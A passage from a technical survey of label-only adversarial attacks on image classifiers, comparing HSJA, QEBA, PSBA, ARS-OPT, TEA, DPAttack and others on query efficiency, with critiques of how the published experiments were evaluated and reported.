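The attacker also has to know the angle between the gradient and the line to the target image, because the shift follows that line. Salmani and colleagues guess the angle's starting value and rate of change, which they tune on 20 images. Their formula for the average starting cosine gives half the value their proof implies, because the last step omits a division by the probability ½. Used as written, the formula makes the first shift twice as long as intended.

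The method also works in a subspace, with n in place of d. The relative value of a shifted probe doesn't depend on the dimension, so on a flat boundary the saving from the subspace multiplies with the saving from the shift. At low accuracy and c* = 1,000, QEBA's fourfold saving and the shift's 5.5-fold saving would together cut the query cost of a gradient estimate by a factor of about 22.

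## Perturbation sizes reached at given query budgets

Researchers evaluate label-only attacks at a fixed number of queries. They report either the distance that remains between the adversarial image and the target image, or the success rate, which is the share of image pairs for which the attack brings that distance below a set threshold.

A success rate means little without such a threshold. The attacker keeps only images with the wanted label, so every run counts as a success before the first gradient estimate, and even an attack that returned the source image unchanged would have a 100% success rate. Li and colleagues report 100% success for both QEBA and NonLinear-BA, and HSJA also has a rate of 100% in this sense.

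Average distances can mislead as well. For three images with distances of 4, 5 and 40, the median is 5, the mean is 16.3, and the mean MSE corresponds to a distance of 23.4. A curve of mean MSE therefore mostly reflects the images where the attack does worst.

### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

In the QEBA paper, Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 using 50 random pairs of ImageNet images. Each cell of the table gives HSJA's success rate, followed by the range across QEBA's three subspaces.

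| MSE threshold (l2 distance) | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (38.8) | 76% / 86% | 98% / 96–100% | 100% / 100% |
| 0.001 (12.3) | 16% / 36–42% | 50% / 74–76% | 84% / 96–98% |
| 0.0001 (3.9) | 2% / 4–8% | 6% / 20–32% | 28% / 66–70% |

With 50 pairs, a true success rate of 50% can easily give a measured rate anywhere from 36% to 64%. At the middle threshold and 5,000 queries, HSJA succeeded on 8 pairs and the three subspace attacks on 18 to 21, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences among the three subspaces are too small to rank them.

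HSJA needs 1.6 to 1.8 times as many queries, estimated by interpolation, to match the success rates QEBA reaches at the middle threshold with 5,000 and 10,000 queries. The flat-boundary formula predicts factors of 3.2 and 2.7 with ρ = 0.5, and 1.6 and 1.3 with ρ = 0.36, the value suggested by the measured cosines. The attack results therefore also suggest that QEBA's subspaces capture less of the gradient than the paper states.

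Face images were easier to attack, which Li and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of classes. On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 100 people from the CelebA dataset, HSJA reached the strictest threshold on 76% of pairs within 5,000 queries, and QEBA did so on 90% to 96%.

For NonLinear-BA, Li and colleagues compared seven attacks on four datasets, again with 50 pairs each and ResNet-18 classifiers. The autoencoder and VAE versions were the most consistent of the nonlinear attacks. They clearly beat HSJA and, in many cases, QEBA.

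On CelebA, with a simple open-mouth classifier, the GAN version's mean MSE fell below 0.0001 after a few hundred queries, while the other projection methods took more than 1,000 and HSJA more than 10,000. In one illustrated run, the distance after 486 queries was 4.0 for the GAN, 13.2 for QEBA with enlarged images and 36.2 for HSJA. But the GAN's last 117 queries had shortened its distance by only 9%. On the other datasets, the GAN version stalled early and the other projection methods overtook it.

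Zhang and colleagues tested PSBA mainly at small query budgets. The next table gives success rates after 2,000 queries on ResNet-18, with 50 pairs per dataset.

| Dataset | MSE threshold | HSJA | QEBA, enlarged images | NonLinear-BA, autoencoder | NonLinear-BA, VAE | PSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 2% | 60% | 46% | 58% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 26% | 82% | 76% | 82% | 94% |
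| CelebA | 0.0001 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 46% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 24% | 54% | 44% | 28% | 54% |

On ImageNet, PSBA and QEBA each succeeded on 27 of the 50 pairs. At all the other budgets from 1,000 to 10,000 queries, their success counts differed by at most one pair. At this threshold, PSBA's trained GAN and search for the right output size gave no measurable advantage over QEBA's method of enlarging small random images. The search uses about 800 queries per pair, which the table doesn't include.

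The ImageNet threshold is also very loose, since it allows changes that are easy to see. For NonLinear-BA, the threshold had been 0.001.

PSBA led on the other three datasets, but only at small budgets. After 1,000 queries on CelebA, it had succeeded on 86% of pairs and QEBA on 48%. By 5,000 queries, their success counts differed by at most one pair on each of the four datasets. The success-rate tables leave out the GAN version of NonLinear-BA, which had been the fastest attack on CelebA.

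Some of the CIFAR-10 figures can't be right as labelled. HSJA's success rate falls from 40% after 3,000 queries to 22% after 5,000, and the VAE's from 96% to 58%. An attacker can always keep the best image found so far, so more queries shouldn't lower the rate. The success rates of seven of the nine attacks fall this way on CIFAR-10, and the other datasets show no similar drop. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues used a stricter CIFAR-10 threshold for the larger budgets than the one they state.

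### Commercial services

The evidence from live services is thinner because Li and colleagues tested QEBA on only one image pair for each of two services. For the face-comparison service Face++, the source image showed a man and the target image a woman. After more than 6,000 queries, HSJA's image still had two visible pairs of eyes. On Microsoft Azure's face-detection service, the attack started from an image of a cat and had to produce one that looked like the woman but in which the service detected no face. HSJA's result had the outline of cat ears behind the woman's head. QEBA's perturbations were smaller and smoother than HSJA's on both services.

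Li and colleagues later attacked Face++ using up to 2,500 queries for each of 40 pairs of CelebA faces. All six projection methods beat HSJA. The nonlinear methods improved faster at first but ended with slightly larger perturbations than the linear ones. The MSE axis of their plot runs from 0.018 down to 0.004, so even the best average distance was around 25, or 16 levels per colour value. In Zhang and colleagues' test on 50 pairs, PSBA had the advantage at small budgets.

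The 40-pair test could have favoured smooth subspaces because Li and colleagues saved each query as a JPEG file before uploading it. JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, so it probably erased more of HSJA's probes, which consist largely of fine-grained noise, than of the smooth probes. HSJA might do better on a service that accepts uncompressed images.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) introduces an untargeted attack called DPAttack and reports the most recent tests on commercial image-labelling services, covering Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga. DPAttack usually needed 10 to 20 queries, whereas ADBA, an earlier attack of the same type, needed tens or hundreds. On Tencent's service, DPAttack's success rate was more than 44 percentage points higher than ADBA's when each colour value could change by up to 0.1.

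That limit allows large changes. If every colour value of a 224×224 image changes by 0.1, the l2 distance is 38.8, the same as PSBA's loose ImageNet threshold. The attack is also untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. The result shows that these services are easy to fool with visible changes, but it can't be compared with the targeted tests on Face++.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

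Only some of the newer attacks estimate a gradient. In the table, l∞ stands for the largest change to any single colour value.

| Attack | Gradient estimate at the boundary | Smaller search space | Goal and main measure | Classifiers include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARS-OPT | Yes | Only in version S | Both goals, l2 | Swin Transformer, CLIP, adversarially trained models |
| PARS-OPT | Yes, with reference gradients | Only in version S | Both goals, l2 | Same as ARS-OPT |
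| TEA | No | No | Targeted, l2 | Three convolutional networks, ViT |
| DPAttack | No | Groups of neighbouring values | Untargeted, l∞ | ResNet-50, CLIP, adversarially trained models |
| Latent Geometric Chords | Yes, in latent space | Yes | Both goals, visual similarity | Convolutional networks, ViT |

Adversarial training uses adversarial examples to teach a model to resist them. CLIP is trained to match images with text, and it classifies an image by choosing the class name that matches it best.

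#### ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT

Xu and colleagues provide the largest comparison that includes HSJA and QEBA. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on the convolutional network Inception-v4 and on Swin. Version S draws the random directions from the space of 56×56 colour images. The table gives mean l2 distances after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
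|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 11.7 | 19.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| QEBA | 3.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.8 | 16.3 | 9.9 | 20.0 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| ARS-OPT, version S | 3.9 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| PARS-OPT, two reference models | 3.1 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 6.9 |

The momentum that ARS-OPT adds to Sign-OPT reduced the distance by almost two thirds in targeted attacks on Swin, but increased it slightly in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. Drawing the random directions from a subspace reduced the distance in all four columns. QEBA, by then five years old, still reached a marginally smaller distance than version S in the first column.

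Reference gradients gave the smallest distances in untargeted attacks, but a subspace without them did better in targeted attacks. In targeted attacks, PARS-OPT reduces the distance quickly at first and then slows down. On Inception-v4, it reached a distance of 22.6 after 6,000 queries, compared with 26.4 for version S of ARS-OPT. After 10,000 queries, version S had the smaller distance, 15.4 compared with 17.2.

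Combining the two kinds of prior knowledge did not always help. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 with two reference models, restricting PARS-OPT's random directions to the subspace raised the distance after 2,000 queries from 9.9 to 20.5. According to Ma and colleagues' formula, better random directions should improve the estimate, so something else probably changed between the two versions.

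CLIP was harder to attack. After 10,000 queries, the mean untargeted distance was 35.7 for Sign-OPT, 24.0 for ARS-OPT and 8.4 for PARS-OPT with two reference models. Xu and colleagues did not report subspace versions, so it is unclear whether a smooth subspace works as well on CLIP. They also report the best results for their attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models, using an adversarially trained reference model.

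#### TEA

Gradient estimation is slow to pay off when the attacker has only a few hundred queries. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, avoid it at the start. Their attack, TEA, assumes that the edges in the source image matter most for its label. (Their paper uses "source" and "target" the other way round.)

TEA first finds the edges with a standard filter and blurs them into a mask. It then moves the other parts of the source image towards the target image, lengthening the step by 10% each time the label stays the same. When the label changes, TEA switches to small patches where the two images still differ a lot, and blends these one at a time. Progress stalls after about 550 to 600 queries, and the attack continues with another method, CGBA-H, which, unlike TEA, estimates the direction perpendicular to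 the boundary.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested 1,000 image pairs on each of four networks. On ResNet-50, TEA's median distance after 500 queries was 46.8, compared with 64.2 for the next best attack. TEA needed an average of 251 queries over the four networks to reduce the original distance by 60%, while the next fastest attack needed 845. But 46.8 is above even PSBA's loose threshold, so the images still look heavily altered.

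The early advantage of starting with TEA shrinks as CGBA-H runs. After 20,000 queries, the median perturbation size on ResNet-50 was 4.0 with TEA's start and 4.2 without it. On ViT, it was 5.0 with TEA's start and 4.6 without it.

#### DPAttack

DPAttack changes every colour value by the same amount, up or down, and searches only for the pattern of plus and minus signs. It builds the first pattern from the frequencies in the target image, which takes no queries. It then flips groups of neighbouring values that share a sign, and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. An ImageNet picture has 6,000 to 20,000 such groups, so the search space is much smaller than the image, though it isn't a linear subspace.

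As with TEA, DPAttack's advantage over ADBA is larger at small query budgets. On ResNet-50, with 200 images and an l∞ limit of 0.05, DPAttack fooled the classifier on 55% of images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%. On a CLIP model, the rates were 39.5% and 7.5% within 50 queries, and 88.5% and 82.5% within 3,000.

The success rates can't be compared directly with Xu and colleagues' distances, even though the l∞ limit of 0.05 allows an l2 distance of up to 19.4 on a 224×224 image, because an attack can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Zhang and colleagues compared HSJA with RayS, an earlier sign-searching attack, in untargeted tests on 100 ImageNet images with up to 10,000 queries. RayS succeeded more often than HSJA at an l∞ limit of 0.05 (100% against 88%) but less often at an MSE limit of 0.0001 (83% against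 92%).

#### Latent Geometric Chords

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) is the closest of these to NonLinear-BA, because it also uses a trained decoder. The attacker encodes the target image as a latent vector, estimates the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary in latent space, and moves the vector along a curve there. The attacker then decodes both the original and the altered vector and adds the difference between the resulting images to the target image, so the decoder's reconstruction errors largely cancel.

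The main tables use two measures of visual similarity. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts and is 0 for identical images. In targeted attacks on ViT after 10,000 queries, the new attack reached an SSIM of 0.988 and an LPIPS of 0.029. CGBA-H reached 0.896 and 0.158, and HSJA reached 0.847 and 0.172.

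These SSIM scores can't be converted into l2 distances. On ResNet-50, the SSIM of the older attack CGBA fell from 0.373 to 0.326 as its budget grew from 1,000 to 10,000 queries, although its search never moves further from the target image in l2 distance. SSIM also tends to fall more for fine noise than for smooth changes of the same l2 size, which favours a decoder with smooth outputs. The same tables don't include QEBA, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement needs a trained network.

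The targeted version may also need more than labels. If the starting image is no longer classified as the target class after encoding, the attacker adjusts its latent vector by gradient descent on a classification loss. In a strictly label-only attack, those gradients would have to come from a reference model.

### Do full-space attacks catch up at large budgets?

An attack confined to a subspace cannot reduce the perturbation below some minimum, so a full-space attack should eventually overtake it. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the full-space attack HSJA had a similar success rate to QEBA's subspaces after 10,000 queries, but only because the threshold was loose enough for nearly every attack to pass. On ResNet-18, HSJA's success rate rose from 24% after 2,000 queries to 96% after 10,000, when the subspaces were at 94% to 100%. In the QEBA experiments, HSJA also matched the subspaces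 after 10,000 queries at an MSE of 0.01, but at 0.0001 it succeeded on 6% of pairs, compared with 20% to 32% for the subspaces.

Distances are clearer evidence, and ARS-OPT allows the cleanest comparison because its two versions are meant to differ only in whether they sample from the full space or a subspace. The table shows the full-space distance divided by the subspace distance, based on the mean distances reported by Xu and colleagues.

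| Queries | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6,000 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 20,000 | – | – | 1.7 | 1.8 |

In untargeted attacks, the ratio hardly changes after 6,000 queries. In targeted attacks, the subspace's advantage keeps growing up to 20,000 queries, whereas the flat-boundary formula with ρ = 0.5 predicts that it falls from 1.9 to 1.4 for a 224×224 image. The formula assumes that the starting point soon stops mattering, but targeted attacks start from an unrelated picture, and their mean distances were still between 35 and 66 after 2,000 queries. Both versions were probably still reducing the distance that came from the starting picture.

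The untargeted ratios do fit the theory in how they differ between the two networks. Inception-v4 takes 299×299 images, which have 268,203 colour values, while the subspace has 9,408 dimensions for both networks. With the same captured share, the advantage √(d/n) would be a third larger on Inception-v4 than on Swin. The measured ratio after 10,000 queries is also a third larger, at 2.4 compared with 1.8. The targeted ratios don't show this difference, so the match could be a coincidence.

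Full-space sampling nearly caught up with subspace sampling in the GeoDA tests described earlier, but by then both median distances were close to 1. The distances in Xu and colleagues' experiments are several times larger, so the attacks there may not have come near the smallest distances they can reach.

PSBA's results on ResNet-18 may show signs of a floor. PSBA selected an output size of 28×28 there, which limits its probes to 2,352 dimensions. On CelebA, it stayed at 96% success from 5,000 to 10,000 queries, while all three QEBA subspaces reached 100%, but the difference is only two pairs.

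The results for AHA, which also samples from a subspace, are mixed. On ResNet-50, Swaminathan and Akgün found that its median distance fell only from 6.8 to 6.4 between 15,000 and 20,000 queries. In Xu and colleagues' targeted test on Inception-v4, it fell from 10.9 to 8.1 over the same interval. None of these experiments reaches 59,000 queries, the crossover that the formula gives for ρ = 0.5, so the prediction is untested at the budgets where it matters most.

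### When the same baseline gives different results

HSJA is the standard baseline, but its reported results vary widely. For targeted attacks on ImageNet with 20,000 queries, Chen and colleagues measured a median distance of 10.95. Xu and colleagues found means of 12.8 on Swin and 19.5 on Inception-v4. Swaminathan and Akgün's median on ResNet-50 was 79.6. On VGG16, their median for HSJA was 85.219 after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 queries, so the attack had apparently stopped improving. A faulty setting seems a more likely cause of these high distances than a real difference between networks, so TEA's lead over HSJA is not informative.

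The l∞ results disagree as well. In untargeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.05, HSJA succeeded on 88% of Zhang and colleagues' images, and half of those successes took fewer than 600 queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, HSJA succeeded on only 21% of images after 5,000 queries. One classifier was a ResNet-18 and the other a ResNet-50, but that difference hardly explains such a large gap.

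HSJA's success rate in the DPAttack experiments also falls from 20% at 300 queries to 16.5% at 400, then rises to 20.5% at 500. This suggests that each budget was a separate run, possibly with new images. With 200 images and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is about three percentage points, so small differences in those tables mean little.

Average query counts are misleading when they include only successful attacks, because an attack that fails on every difficult image can still have a low average. In a targeted test by Zhang and colleagues with an MSE threshold of 0.01, RayS took 2,479 queries on average and HSJA took 3,183, but RayS succeeded on 2% of the images and HSJA on 99%.

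A fair comparison also gives the baseline the same resources as the new attack. In their survey of black-box attacks, Suya and colleagues overturned a published claim of superiority by giving a weaker baseline access to reference models. The same check changes how PARS-OPT's results should be interpreted. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, PARS-OPT reached a distance of 3.05, about a quarter of HSJA's, but Prior-OPT, which has the same two reference models and no momentum, reached 3.12. Momentum made a larger difference on Swin, where PARS-OPT reached 3.2 and Prior-OPT 4.9.

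No published experiment covered here compares TEA with ARS-OPT directly, but both papers compare their attacks with CGBA-H. After 20,000 queries in targeted attacks, ARS-OPT's version S reached 64% of CGBA-H's mean distance on Inception-v4 and 35% on Swin. TEA followed by CGBA-H reached between 96% and 107% of the median distance of CGBA-H alone. At around 2,000 queries, TEA did better relative to CGBA-H on convolutional networks. ARS-OPT's version S was 5% behind CGBA-H on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries, while TEA was 25% ahead on ResNet-50 after 2,500. If CGBA-H ran equally well in both sets of experiments, these results suggest using TEA for small budgets and a subspace attack with momentum for large ones.
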